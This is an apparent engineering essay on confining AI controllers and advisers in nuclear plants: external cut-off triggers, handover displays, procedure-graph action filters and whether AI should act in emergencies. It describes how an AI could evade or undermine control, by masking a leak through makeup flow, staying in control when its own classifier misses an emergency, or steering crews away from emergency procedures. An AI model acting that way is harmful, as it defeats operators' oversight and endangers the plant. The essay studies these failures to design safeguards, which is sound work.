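If all four kinds of independence hold, the most urgent protections in a pressurized water reactor still work when the AI fails during a coolant leak. The protection system still trips the reactor when pressure falls to its limit. Safety injection still starts, and the AI cannot stop it. Operators can still trip the reactor by hand, and the safety-grade instruments still show what their sensors measure. The third step of the argument is therefore sound and important.

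The fourth step also depends on the premise that the safety systems can protect the plant whatever the crew does. Three Mile Island is a counterexample, because the operators there cut back the safety injection. No isolation device would have helped, because the operators were authorized to give the harmful command.

People also make the decision to enter the emergency operating procedures (EOPs), and they may be reading the AI's output when they make it. Bae and colleagues' concession that the AI's information may affect an operator's judgement therefore undermines the fourth step, even if the other three are beyond dispute.

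### Bye's case for confinement

Andreas Bye, a researcher on the Halden project at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, makes the developers' argument more carefully in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026). Bye starts with a machine learning controller from the chemical industry that maintained the level in a tank where a conventional controller could not be used. To judge whether a nuclear plant could use a similar controller, Bye applies the NRC's three questions about risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

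Confinement helps with the first two questions. If the controller has a limited set of inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use and find out how it fails and how often. Backup safety systems deal with the third by limiting the consequences of a failure. The plant's safety claims can then depend on the conventional systems, and the AI can be useful without being safe in itself.

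Bye notes that AI engineers may be pleased with correct answers 94 percent of the time, whereas nuclear process control calls for failure rates of around one in a million. AI is unlikely to meet that standard, but a confined controller with a conventional backup does not need to meet it alone.

Bye doesn't extend this reassurance to every system labelled non-safety. Bye's control loop includes the human operators and every function that directly influences the plant in real time. An AI that filters alarms or suggests diagnoses is therefore inside the loop even if it isn't connected to any equipment. A search tool for past operating experience is outside the loop while engineers use it at their desks, but comes inside if someone connects it to a system that advises the control room.

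Bye leaves open whether such systems have hidden links, or whether engineers can really confine them to their intended use. Bye offers no fixed criteria for deciding that a system is confined, and also wonders whether AI will bring unforeseen common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several systems. Bye concludes that AI should not operate in the control loop without human oversight.

Confinement works better for the tank controller than for an adviser. The tank controller's output is a command to adjust the level, and engineers can test it over the whole range of levels. An adviser's output is a diagnosis on a screen, which could lead a crew to take any action its controls allow, or to take none. The backup is also weaker for an adviser. When a plant's accident analysis counts on the crew to act within 30 minutes, and the crew uses the AI to decide what to do, part of the safety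 claim depends on the AI.

### Three designs

An AI with one screen and no control outputs easily satisfies all four kinds of independence. It receives plant data over a one-way link and can't move a valve. But it can still show a broken steam generator tube as a letdown leak and keep the crew in an abnormal operating procedure (AOP).

The protection system limits some of the resulting delays. In an example with invented times, falling pressurizer level requires the crew to trip the reactor at 2:10, but the crew believes what the screen shows and continues the abnormal operating procedure. At 2:31 the pressure reaches the limit for an automatic trip, and the control rods drop.

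longest delay in tripping = time of automatic trip − time a manual trip was required

Here that is 21 minutes. At a Westinghouse plant, the crew also entered E-0 at least 21 minutes late, but the trip alarms now make the need for E-0 obvious.

Some entry conditions, such as a warm suppression pool in a boiling water reactor, have no automatic trip to limit the delay. If the AI hides the alarm, the delay lasts until somebody checks the temperature. The least connected of the three designs can therefore cause the longest delay in a plant where entry depends on people noticing a single reading.

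When an AI controls charging flow, it can be hard to keep its "non-safety" control separate from safety equipment. At many Westinghouse plants, the charging pumps also serve as safety injection pumps. Under IEEE 603, equipment that does both jobs is part of the safety systems, so an AI that adjusted those pumps would be controlling safety equipment. KAERI's developers list the automation of safety-class equipment among their unresolved licensing issues. The APR1400 has separate pumps for safety injection, which makes the separation clearer.

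Even there, the normal makeup equipment sometimes matters to safety. NRC Criterion 33 requires a makeup system that can protect the fuel during small coolant leaks using the pumps, pipes and valves that maintain the coolant in normal operation.

Priority logic resolves direct conflicts between the AI and the protection system. When the protection system signals for injection, that signal overrides the AI's commands to the pumps and valves. But the protection system sends the signal only after a reading passes its limit, and the AI's makeup water can hold the readings up. Because both systems act on the same water, this masking lets the AI affect the protection system without sending it a message, even though their cabinets, wires and software are separate.

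An AI with only a screen, as in the first design, can distract the crew from a manual trip, but it can't delay the automatic trip, which limits how long the reactor keeps running. An AI that controls charging can delay both, so that limit is no longer fixed. In the earlier leak example, the makeup water that delayed the cue for a manual trip would also have helped maintain pressure, so it would probably have delayed an automatic low-pressure trip too.

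The reviewers' worst-case assumption covers part of this problem. They should consider a leak during which the charging controller keeps adding water. They would probably find that the core stays covered and the safety systems can still cope, which is good evidence that makeup alone would not cause a core damage accident. But the calculation does not show how long the crew is unaware of the leak.

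Criterion 24 allows an AI to share sensors with the protection system under conditions that a designer can check by counting channels. Suppose four channels measure pressurizer pressure, any two can trip the reactor, and an AI controls pressure using the first. If that channel drifts high, the AI lowers the real pressure, so one fault both disturbs the plant and disables a protection channel. Three good channels remain, and if one of them fails at random, the other two can still trip the reactor. If there were only three channels in total, the same two faults would leave one, and the reactor would not trip on pressurizer pressure.

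The count works only if the channels fail separately. A calibration mistake repeated on all four would mislead the protection system, the AI and the crew together, and an isolation device would pass the wrong number along unchanged. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes common inputs among the features that can make separate digital systems fail together. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry group, warns in its *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021) that integrating functions and interfaces in digital safety systems can defeat their built-in redundancy.

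The usual defence is diversity, which means measuring the same problem in different ways. Diversity also helps the crew, provided the AI does not filter out the second reading.

Sharing sensors also has an advantage for EOP entry. The protection system's instruments are among the best in the plant, and an AI that reads all four channels can detect when one disagrees with the others. The same readings could feed a list of EOP entry conditions directly, without passing through the AI. That would help the crew notice if the AI misinterpreted good data, but not if all four channels had the same error.

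## Switching automation off at the start of an emergency

Separation limits which equipment an AI can reach, and a mode limit, such as KAERI's ban on acting in an emergency, restricts when it may act. A rule like that takes one line in a design document, but the engineer who builds it has to settle five things:

1. what signal ends the AI's authority
2. which equipment detects that signal
3. what happens to commands the AI has already sent
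4. what state the valves, pumps and switches end up in
5. what the crew learns about the change, and when

The most important choice is which equipment detects the emergency. If the AI's own classifier does, the rule for switching the AI off depends on the component it is meant to restrain. When the classifier misses an emergency, the AI stays on just when the crew needs it off.

A better classifier makes this failure rarer, but a single error still causes both the wrong diagnosis and the failure to stop. Suppose an AI mistakes 2 percent of emergencies for abnormal states. If nothing else can end its authority, it stays in control in all of those cases. If a separate device can also end its authority, and that device misses 2 percent of emergencies for unrelated reasons, the AI stays in control in only 0.02 × 0.02 of emergencies, or 4 in 10,000. Most of that gain disappears if both rely on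 the same faulty sensor.

The detector and the cut-off therefore both belong outside the AI. In KAERI's design, the control agent passes commands to the plant's control system, so that connection is a natural place for the cut-off. It is also safer to let the AI act only while it receives a permission signal than to let it act until it receives a stop command, because a broken wire would then stop the AI instead of leaving it running.

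### Commands in progress and the state of the controls

When an AI loses authority, it may have just sent a target, such as a charging flow. It may be moving equipment, such as a control rod, or be halfway through a sequence that opens a valve and then starts a pump. Engineers can freeze the equipment where it is, return it to an ordinary controller, or send it to a preset position.

None of these options suits all equipment. During a leak, the charging flow should stay high, because returning it to its normal setting would drain the loop faster. Rods that the AI is withdrawing should stop at once. A pump that has started before its valve has opened may need to stop too. The designers have to choose for each piece of equipment, and commands from the protection system must still override their choice.

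On November 3, 2006, during a reactor startup at the Palisades plant in Michigan, an NRC inspector found that the control switches for both trains of auxiliary feedwater were not set for automatic start. No AI was involved, but an AI that moved such switches during a startup and then lost authority could leave them the same way. The crew would then enter an emergency procedure that assumes automatic equipment is ready, even though this equipment would not be. E-0 has the crew check for this kind of failure, but the check takes time.

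### Four possible triggers

There is little official guidance on choosing the signal that switches automation off. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) studied systems that change their own level of automation as conditions change. The triggers they list are an operator's command, the operator's condition (such as fatigue), the operator's performance, the state of the system, a specific event, or a combination of these. They concluded that NRC guidance was insufficient for judging which kind of trigger suits a given system or what its threshold should be.

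The reactor trip signal is the obvious candidate for switching off the AI. Safety-grade equipment already produces it, and a one-way link can carry it to the AI's cut-off without weakening the separation between that equipment and the AI. It suits the APR1400 particularly well, because the plant's emergency procedures begin with the trip. False triggers do almost no extra harm, because the crew has to take over and follow the procedures even after a spurious trip.

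A reactor trip would have worked well as the signal to switch off automation during an event at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 16, 2018* (2018), a turbine bypass valve failed open while Unit 1 was starting up at about 2 percent power, and the reactor coolant began to cool too much. The crew tripped the reactor by hand and entered the emergency procedure for overcooling. An AI running the startup would have lost its authority at the trip. The crew needed sole control of the panel because automatic steam line isolation had worked on only two of four channels, and they had to actuate the other two themselves.

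But the trip signal misses any emergency that has not yet caused a trip, including a leak in which the crew should have tripped the reactor and hasn't. It also misses readings such as a high suppression pool temperature, which require a boiling water reactor's crew to enter the emergency procedures even at full power.

A reactor can shut down without tripping. In *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, Beaulieu (2010) circulated a draft NRC notice about a shutdown at the Callaway plant in Missouri. Falling coolant temperature lowered the pressurizer level until letdown closed automatically. After the operators tripped the turbine, the chain reaction died away on its own, and they did not insert the control rods for almost two hours. This was not an emergency, but an AI whose authority ended only at a reactor trip would have kept control throughout.

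**A fixed-logic monitor** is a simple device that compares readings with the entry conditions and uses no machine learning. It can end the AI's authority when drywell pressure passes 1.69 pounds per square inch, whatever the AI's diagnosis. The same signal can alert the crew that the plant has met an entry condition, so the monitor is the only one of the four triggers that directly prompts the crew to enter the procedures.

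The monitor misses emergencies in which the AI's own actions or a faulty sensor keep the readings normal. It is also less reliable for conditions that call for judgement. Engineers can turn "the level keeps falling despite extra water" into a fixed rule, such as maximum charging flow and a falling level for two minutes, but the rule will sometimes trigger too early or too late.

The correct limits also change with the state of the plant. A pressure below 1,500 psi is alarming at full power but normal in a planned cooldown, so the monitor needs an input that selects the right list of limits. If the AI supplies that input, the monitor depends on the AI again. A crew-operated switch or an independent measurement of temperature and pressure avoids this.

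A false trigger from the monitor can disrupt work, because the crew may have to take over in the middle of a startup that lasts more than 20 hours. Requiring two of four sensors to agree would prevent many false triggers. Higgins and colleagues also warn that a reading may drift back and forth across a threshold and change the automation every few seconds. A latch solves this by keeping the AI off after the first crossing until an operator restores it. In a boiling water reactor, a brief but real crossing is a valid trigger, because the crew must still enter the emergency operating procedures.

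An operator's switch lets a person turn off the automation in response to anything they notice, including behaviour that no engineer listed, such as a controller that keeps making the same correction. A needless press does little harm because the operator is already paying attention. But an operator who believes the AI's diagnosis has no reason to press the switch. The switch should cut off all the AI's outputs together, without relying on the AI software. A stop command sent to the software will not work if the software has frozen, and an operator can easily miss a switch if each control loop has its own.

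**A timeout** ends the AI's authority if an expected signal does not arrive. A watchdog timer can require the software to send a signal every second, which detects a crash or freeze. Another version requires an operator to confirm every half hour that the AI should continue, which detects an absent or distracted crew. Neither detects an emergency, so neither would stop an AI that runs smoothly with a wrong diagnosis.

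If operators had to confirm every half hour, they would do so about 40 times during a 20-hour startup. They would probably start to confirm by habit, and if they missed a confirmation, control of the plant could return to them while they were busy with something else.

The triggers are easy enough to combine. A sensible arrangement would let any one of them remove the AI's authority but let only an operator restore it, after checking that no entry condition remains. However, combining the triggers also combines their false triggers. If crews lose the AI needlessly every few days, they will be tempted to restore it without checking.

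### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2010

The best-known failed handover at a nuclear plant happened at the same unit eight years before the overcooling event. Beaulieu's draft describes it in detail. The NRC's *Information Notices* lists the final version as Information Notice 2011-02, dated January 31, 2011.

On April 25, 2010, Unit 1 was at about 20 percent power after refuelling. The nuclear instruments, which measure power from the neutrons that leave the core, read about 30 percent, so technicians were about to correct them. The plant's integrated control system (ICS) used the same instruments to position the control rods, and it would have reacted to the correction as if power had changed. The procedure therefore required a control room operator to put the control rod station in manual first.

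The technician told an operator, "We are ready to place ICS to manual." The operator replied, "ICS is in manual." Neither moved the switch, so the rod station stayed in automatic. When the technicians made the adjustment, the controller withdrew the rods for about 38 seconds, and indicated power rose to 49.55 percent. According to the plant's event notification, the reactor shut down when two of its four protection channels tripped, one on high power and the other on high coolant pressure. All the rods went in, and the plant needed no other safety system.

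The operators did not have time to work out why the rods were moving. Beaulieu's draft lists the causes as a failure to follow the calibration procedure, the miscommunication, the lack of a briefing before the job, and poor supervision.

Strictly speaking, the transfer of control never began, though Mascherona and colleagues cite this event as an incomplete transfer. The technician took a spoken reply as proof of the machine's state. The technician and the person who replied also both referred to the ICS as a whole, when the step concerned one station within it. The controller responded to its readings as its designers intended.

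The protection system tripped the reactor before anyone had to make a decision, so the event did not delay an emergency procedure. But it suggests that a handover should not depend on conversation. If the equipment had blocked the calibration until the rod station signaled that it was in manual, the misunderstanding would have caused a delay of only a few seconds. The 38 seconds are also a useful benchmark, because a mode limit that relies on an operator noticing and pressing a switch would have been too slow.

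### What a crew needs at handover

Mascherona and colleagues argue that acceptable handover risk is the essential criterion for highly automated designs. NUREG-0700 covers several of the unsafe handovers that their STPA found. Higgins and colleagues quote the 2020 edition's automation guidelines. For the January 2026 revision, O'Hara and colleagues list only general readability and format edits to those guidelines and to the ones on computer-based procedures and degraded equipment.

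**Readiness** comes first. If automation can change for reasons other than an operator's request, the guidelines say that operators should have notice and "adequate time to override the change". For a slow fault, the notice can be calculated:

time to limit = distance from the limit ÷ rate of approach

If a crew needs eight minutes to understand the state of the plant, the warning should come at least eight minutes before the reading reaches the limit. A sudden trip comes without warning, so the crew has to rely on what the displays already show.

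The override is harder to reconcile with a mode limit, because an operator who can block an unwanted change can also keep the AI running after the plant has met an entry condition, perhaps reassured by the AI's diagnosis. Higgins and colleagues found that the guidelines do not adequately cover controls for overriding changes that the operator did not request. It seems best for an emergency cut-off to warn the crew without letting them override it. The crew could still restore the AI after leaving the emergency procedures.

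**Residual actions** are commands that remain in effect after the AI has lost authority. At handover, the crew needs a short list of them showing which valves the AI moved, which flows it raised and which automatic functions it bypassed. The guidelines for computer-based procedures cover a similar situation, when the procedure screens fail and the crew has to continue on paper. The crew should be able to tell which procedures were open, which steps were complete and which conditions still needed watching. An AI that works through a startup procedure should leave the same record, stored where a software crash can't erase it.

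The display should always show who holds control. Under the guidelines, displays "should identify the roles and responsibilities of human and automation agents" when the two share a task. After a change, the display should state what caused it and "confirm that a change in automation has taken place". The two people at Arkansas Nuclear One would have seen no such confirmation, but that would have helped only if the technician had known to wait for one.

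The guidelines also call for an alert when automation fails to start on its own. A mode limit also needs an alert for when automation fails to stop. Equipment that measures whether its commands are still reaching the plant should trigger this alert, because software that is still running may report that it has stopped.

Operators also have to be able to tell whether an AI has lost authority because of an emergency or has broken down. If one message covers both cases, a crew that has seen the software crash several times may treat a real emergency as another crash. "AI off: drywell pressure above entry limit" would be much harder to misread than "AI unavailable". NUREG-0700's section on degraded conditions includes guidelines on alarms for failed control systems, the cause of a failure, and moving to backup systems. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*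 (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) gives the basis for that section, drawing on experiments, operating experience and failures of digital systems.

The 2026 revision adds a section on making the parts of a control room work together, with guidance on displays the whole crew can see. A shared display is a good place to show who has control because it gives the supervisor reading the procedure and the operator at the panel the same information. Whether the AI may keep giving advice after it loses control of equipment is a separate question.

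### Limits on newer AI agents

Developers of language-model agents have proposed more selective limits than switching the whole system off, such as restricting an agent to actions that a written procedure allows.

In *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) turn a procedure into a graph that links steps, conditions and pieces of equipment. An AI agent, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, receives the state of a plant simulator, the relevant part of the graph and a list of permitted actions. It proposes one action, and separate software checks whether the action is on the list, its value is in range and the simulator can carry it out. Accepted actions go to the simulator. Rejected actions do not, but they are logged with the reason for rejection, the procedure step and the state of the plant.

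The published test used a graph with 99 nodes, 85 connections and 25 defined actions. A script produced two valid actions and four deliberately invalid ones. The software accepted a move to the next step and a feedwater valve setting of 1. It rejected a valve setting of 1.5, which exceeded the maximum of 1, and two branches that the procedure did not offer. It also rejected an attempt to trip the reactor, because a trip was "not linked to current procedure context".

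That last rejection is reasonable if the aim is to keep an AI away from the trip switch, but it exposes a problem with relying on procedure graphs for entry into the emergency operating procedures (EOPs). A plant can meet the conditions for a trip during any step of an abnormal operating procedure (AOP), including steps whose text never mentions one. If the graph copies only the written steps, it may contain no route out of the AOP. If the agent's advice to the crew passes through the same filter, a correct recommendation to trip could be logged without reaching the crew, and nobody might read the log until the next day.

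Designers could connect every step to the reactor trip and the first emergency operating procedure, or send any rejected trip attempt straight to the crew as an alarm. The crew should know if an agent repeatedly tries to leave its procedure, even though the agent might be wrong.

The test showed that the software can sort and record actions. Park and colleagues did not set out to measure how well the agent operates a plant, and their scenario was an abnormal event with no EOP entry. They leave a full check of each action against the meaning of the current procedure step for later work. They rely on the recorded actions and plant states because they do not treat the agent's stated reasons as a true account of how it chose.

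*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) limits what the AI may do according to risk. A neural network identifies the fault, and other software maps the procedure onto the control room's screens. A simulated operator then estimates the time and workload the steps will involve, while a language model estimates the chance of human error. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain pieces of evidence into one probability, feeds a "safety gate". When the risk is low, the gate may allow the AI to help with minor screen navigation. Above a threshold, the AI may only make suggestions, and an operator has to approve each action.

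Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using shutdown procedures. Their description of the experiment lists three graduate students as participants, but their discussion of the results mentions six. They compared the system's estimates of workload and task time with the participants' questionnaires and cursor movements, and mapped written steps to locations on the screen. They did not time entry into an EOP or report how many actions the gate blocked.

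As a mode limit, the gate has several weaknesses. It responds to the risk of operator error, so it may not respond when the plant passes an entry condition if a calm, capable operator keeps the estimated risk low. Its inputs come from a neural network and a language model, so the limit again depends on learned components. The language model's calculation can take up to 150 seconds, about four times as long as the rod withdrawal at Arkansas Nuclear One. The gate also requires more human approvals when the operator is estimated to be overloaded, and in the trial, the busiest operator's estimated mental workload was already at the top of the scale.

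The part of NuHF-Claw that maps procedures to screens comes from an earlier system, *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which carries out procedures by taking over the computer and clicking the on-screen controls as a person would. If a plant used it that way, the control system might be unable to tell the AI's commands from the operator's. Cutting off the AI would then mean cutting off the workstation, and a priority module would give both sets of commands the same rank. An AI that controls equipment should therefore have its own identifiable connection.

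### A leak during heat-up

This example uses invented numbers to show how far apart the triggers can be. A pressurized water reactor is heating up toward hot standby with its control rods fully inserted. Its emergency procedures already apply, but the crew has blocked the automatic injection signal for low pressure, as the heat-up procedure requires. An AI controls charging and letdown. The warming coolant expands by 30 gallons a minute, so the AI removes 30 gallons a minute more than it adds.

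A leak of 130 gallons a minute begins at 1:00. One entry condition is a pressurizer level that is reached once the loop has lost 1,950 gallons.

time to entry condition = 1,950 ÷ (leak − expansion − net makeup)

If the flows stayed as they were, net makeup would be −30 gallons a minute, the level would fall by 130 gallons a minute, and the plant would meet the entry condition at 1:15. Instead, the AI quickly closes letdown and raises charging until net makeup reaches its maximum of 70 gallons a minute. The level then falls by only 30 gallons a minute, and the plant doesn't meet the entry condition until 2:05.

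Each row of this table treats the trigger as if it were the only one.

| Time | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1:05 | Fixed-logic monitor with an added limit on makeup | Makeup has been far above the heat-up value for five minutes, and the crew gets an alarm |
| 1:20 | Half-hourly timeout, last confirmed at 12:50 | The AI loses authority unless an operator confirms; if one does so by habit, the next chance is 1:50 |
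| No fixed time | Operator's switch | Someone notices that letdown is closed during a heat-up |
| 2:05 | Fixed-logic monitor of entry conditions only | The level passes the limit, the AI loses authority, and the crew learns that it must enter the procedures |
| 2:30 | Trip signal | High containment pressure starts safety injection, which in this plant also produces a trip signal |

The alarm at 1:05 should leave the flows where the AI set them, which gives the crew an hour before the loop reaches the entry condition. Returning the flows to their earlier settings would leave less than 14 minutes, because the loop would be losing 130 gallons a minute and can lose only 1,800 more before it reaches that condition. With an hour, the crew can open the abnormal operating procedure for coolant leakage, see that charging is at its maximum and the level is still falling, and enter the emergency procedures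 without waiting for the entry condition. If that takes ten minutes, the crew enters at 1:15, as early as it would have if the AI had never masked the leak.

If a crew has only the monitor of entry conditions and needs eight minutes to prepare, it should get a warning at 1:57, when the level is 240 gallons above the limit. Suppose it then opens the emergency procedure at 2:08. The delay is three minutes if measured from when the actual reading meets the entry condition, but 53 minutes if measured from 1:15, when the plant would have met the condition without the AI's makeup. By 2:08, the leak has released 8,840 gallons.

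## The case for using AI during emergencies

A cut-off can remove an AI's control of pumps and valves while leaving its screen on. KAERI's rule is stricter because it bars the system from acting at all in an emergency. Other Korean researchers are building AI specifically for emergencies, arguing that this is when crews most need help.

### The argument against a blanket exclusion

Automatic controllers handle most tasks at full power, but startup, shutdown and much of an emergency depend on operators working by hand. In the Chosun University doctoral thesis *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Daeil Lee (2023) considers these periods prone to error because they involve many decisions and manual actions, and because some procedure steps give only a goal. A ban on AI in emergencies would therefore exclude it from some of the least automated work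 in the plant.

*Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses* (Kang and Lee, 2022) cites a risk analysis of a Korean plant in which human errors accounted for 44 percent of the core damage frequency, the calculated yearly chance of core damage. Kang and Lee partly blame the written procedures, which have to cover every case, so a crew under stress works through many checks that don't apply while the plant keeps changing. Xiao and colleagues add that digital control rooms have brought new risks because operators now act through on-screen controls.

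Choosing a procedure is also hard before a reactor trips. An APR1400 crew has more than 80 abnormal operating procedures, each covering several kinds of event, according to Kim and Kim (2026), in *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions*. Of the 183 unplanned reactor trips they count at Korean plants since 2000, 157 began as abnormal situations. Small modular reactors could make the choice harder, since some concepts assign three operators to as many as twelve reactors.

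These figures don't show how much AI would help. The 44 percent covers human error in general, not just slow detection or a wrong choice of procedure. Many of the 157 abnormal situations may have ended in a trip whatever the crew did, because some equipment failures trip a reactor within seconds. Hanbit supports the developers' case better. Its crew took 11 hours to carry out a shutdown that the rules required immediately, and a prompt linking the 5 percent power limit to the required trip might have saved nearly all of that time.

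### EGIS and the first emergency steps

Kang and Lee, of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, designed the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS) to replace the immediate actions and diagnosis at the start of the emergency procedures. EGIS starts when the reactor trips or meets the conditions for a trip.

A crew using paper procedures checks the plant one step at a time. EGIS compares all the relevant readings with their limits at once and uses if-then rules from the procedure to identify the tasks the plant needs. For example, it prompts operators to stop the reactor coolant pumps if a safety injection pump is running and pressurizer pressure is below 97 kilograms per square centimetre. It then uses a model of how the plant's functions depend on each other to trace the consequences of each fault, such as a failed pump leading to a loss of core cooling. The only learned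 part is a neural network that identifies the accident. Once the network has done so, operators can press a button to open the matching recovery procedure.

Kang and Lee tested the system on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, KAERI's model of a Westinghouse plant with three coolant loops. They simulated four versions of a 30-square-centimetre break in the coolant system. The ordinary procedure required operators to check 71 devices or instruments, not counting the diagnostic steps.

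| Simulated fault | Checks left for the operator with EGIS |
|---|---|
| Coolant leak only | 0 |
| Leak, and safety injection fails to start automatically | 3 |
| Leak, and one charging pump fails | 1 |
| Leak, and the tank supplying the injection pumps is low | 0 |

The simulator closes a tank's valves and stops injection when the tank's level falls below 37.5 percent. EGIS warned of the low level at 38 percent, while the existing procedure does not check the tank. A similar warning could have helped the crew at Robinson, where the pump seals lost their remaining cooling when a tank ran dry.

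Fewer checks should save time, but Kang and Lee did not measure how much, and no crew took part in their study. They acknowledge that the 71 checks also help operators understand the overall state of the plant. They call misinformation or too much information the biggest problem with EGIS.

In *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*, Kang and Lee describe a test of a later version of EGIS. Seven graduate students in nuclear engineering each handled a 20-square-centimetre leak with paper procedures and with EGIS. They took an average of 24 minutes 8 seconds with paper and 12 minutes 30 seconds with EGIS, a statistically significant difference. In the earlier time-margin example, a crew needed 12 minutes to carry out the steps and had 10 minutes to spare. Halving the 12 minutes would raise the margin to 16 minutes, the same gain as entering the procedure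 six minutes sooner.

However, the comparison favours EGIS in two ways. The designers assumed that a separate AI had already diagnosed the accident correctly, so the students had to diagnose it themselves only when they used paper. APR1400 crews already have computerized procedures, so they would probably gain less from EGIS than students switching from paper.

The error counts are weaker evidence than the times. The students made eight errors with paper and none with EGIS, but six of the eight were on tasks that weren't counted in the EGIS runs. On the six tasks counted with both methods, they made two errors in 42 attempts with paper and none in 42 with EGIS. If errors were equally likely with either method, two errors would both occur with paper about a quarter of the time.

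The students were already following the emergency procedures when the trial began, so it did not test entry into them. The trial supports using AI to speed up the work after entry, but only when the AI has diagnosed the accident correctly.

### Time to trip and entry conditions

Cho and Lee's display addresses the entry problem more directly, although it deals with abnormal operating procedures (AOPs). It compares readings with entry conditions, can flag a departure from normal before the first alarm sounds, and has a button that opens the matching procedure. Cho and Lee have not yet tested it with operators, but they plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure response time, diagnostic accuracy and situation awareness.

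Its colour-coded countdown to a trip could reassure a crew at the wrong moment. In the earlier example of a crew that believed a wrong diagnosis, the pressurizer level required a manual trip at 2:10, but the automatic trip did not come until 2:31. A countdown to the automatic trip would have shown 21 minutes remaining when the crew should have been entering E-0. It would have reached zero at 2:10 if it had counted down to the nearest EOP entry condition instead.

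Three licensed crews have tried a related tool, Idaho National Laboratory's computerized operator support system, in two simulator studies. The system detects faults early and uses computer-based procedures to advise on the response. One demonstration involves a coolant leak that would require a reactor trip unless the crew dealt with it very quickly. Good advice could prevent an emergency in that case, but the crew would be using the tool in the same few minutes in which it might have to trip the reactor.

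### AI that carries out the response

Some researchers want AI to operate the plant after a reactor trip. In *Autonomous Algorithm for Safety Function State of Nuclear Power Plant*, Lee and Kim (2017) aimed to move the safety systems from shared to autonomous control, in which people have little or no role beyond critical decisions. They organized the plant into safety functions, the systems that serve each function, and the pumps and valves in each system. A neural network for time-series data controlled these components on the Compact Nuclear Simulator.

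In *Conceptual design of autonomous emergency operation system for nuclear power plants*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) extended this into a concept for a plant-wide system that would handle emergencies "with reduced operator intervention". They proposed design requirements and an architecture of several modules, and combined their earlier work into a prototype.

Daeil Lee's thesis has the most detailed results. After a loss-of-coolant accident and a reactor trip, the plant has to cool from about 260 °C to 170 °C, and its pressure has to fall from 80 to 29.5 kilograms per square centimetre, before the shutdown cooling system can take over. Operators may not cool it faster than 55 °C an hour, so cooling takes at least 98 minutes. They also have to keep pressure and temperature within a permitted band.

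Written rules controlled the equipment with clear on and off conditions, such as the pressurizer heaters and the reactor coolant pumps. A reinforcement learning agent controlled the pressurizer spray, steam dump valve, auxiliary feedwater valve, and safety injection pump and valve. Every second, the agent lost points based on how far the temperature was from a calculated cooling line and the pressure was from its final target. A training run ended when the plant left the permitted band or reached the point where shutdown cooling could begin. After more than 800 runs, the agent brought the simulated plant to that point within the limits.

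That is a useful result for a long, laborious task, but it does not affect entry, because the agent starts after the trip. The agent's control of safety injection is also a serious concern. Its success criteria include a pressurizer level between 20 and 76 percent, and none of its five plant readings measures the water in the reactor vessel. Given the misleading pressurizer level that operators saw at Three Mile Island, the agent might cut back injection as they did. The thesis tested the agent only in simulation and describes licensing as unsolved.

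Kim and Kim apply reinforcement learning before the emergency. Their agents try to restore a failing function without first identifying the fault, which avoids the risk of misclassifying an unfamiliar accident. The full design has 22 agents, each responsible for one function or system, but the trial used only the six that handle steam generation. In a small-reactor simulator distributed by the International Atomic Energy Agency, these six responded to a weakened feedwater pump by starting another pump, and to a broken heat exchanger tube by opening a bypass valve. Feedwater flow returned toward normal in the first case and began to stabilize in the second. Kim and Kim call this a qualitative proof of concept.

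The same strength could delay entry into emergency operating procedures. If agents like these restored the pressurizer level during a leak without identifying the leak, they would be working as designed but would hide the leak from the crew. The crew would need an alarm on how much the agents were correcting the level to learn of it.

### Four roles for AI in an emergency

Using AI in an emergency can mean having it prompt the crew to enter the emergency operating procedures, advise on the steps, carry them out, or decide that entry is unnecessary.

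| Role | Example | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting entry | A message that drywell pressure has passed its entry limit | A false prompt causes an unnecessary entry; a missing one leaves the crew with its ordinary instruments |
| Advising on steps | EGIS pointing out a failed charging pump | The crew misses a task or does the wrong one, though it is already in the emergency procedures |
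| Carrying out steps | An agent adjusting safety injection | The plant changes before anyone has checked the decision |
| Deciding not to enter | A message that the leak is minor and the crew should stay in the AOP | The crew stays out of procedures it should be using |

Designers can let an AI prompt operators to enter emergency operating procedures without letting it decide against entry, because the two functions require different outputs. Prompting requires only one message, "enter now", so engineers can build the software and display without a message that entry is unnecessary. They can also test this restriction by feeding the device thousands of simulated plant states and confirming that it never produces any other message.

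AI tools built for other roles can still discourage the crew from entering the emergency operating procedures, for example by diagnosing a minor leak or labelling a true reading as a sensor fault. Kim and Kim's agents could have the same effect without displaying anything. A ban on the AI deciding against entry therefore has to cover everything it shows or does that could keep the crew out of the procedures.

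### One-way authority

One way to ban AI from delaying emergency operating procedures is to let it recommend entering them but never advise against entry or cancel it. This rule is an inference from the ways automation can cause delay, not an established nuclear requirement. Plants already apply the same principle to the protection system, which can trip the reactor but can't stop an operator from tripping it.

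The AI could call for entry into the emergency operating procedures, show the readings behind the call and repeat it. It could not hide an entry alarm, rate the need for entry as low, or withdraw a call because the reading had recovered. If it detected a possible sensor fault, it could ask the crew to check another instrument, but the call would stay on the screen. While a call was open, the display should remove any diagnosis that supported using an abnormal operating procedure instead. Only the crew could dismiss the call, using instruments that do not depend on the AI.

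### False prompts

The consequences of a false prompt depend on the plant. A boiling water reactor can stay at full power while its crew checks it, but in a Westinghouse plant or an APR1400, following a false prompt could mean tripping a healthy reactor.

False prompts could also become far more common than real ones. An AI that assessed the plant once a minute and made one false call in every 100,000 assessments would make about five false calls a year. If the crew needed a prompt once every two years, only about one call in twelve would be real, and operators would soon expect the next one to be false. If the AI were correct only 94 percent of the time, which is Bye's figure, and every error were a false call for entry, it would make about 86 false calls a day.

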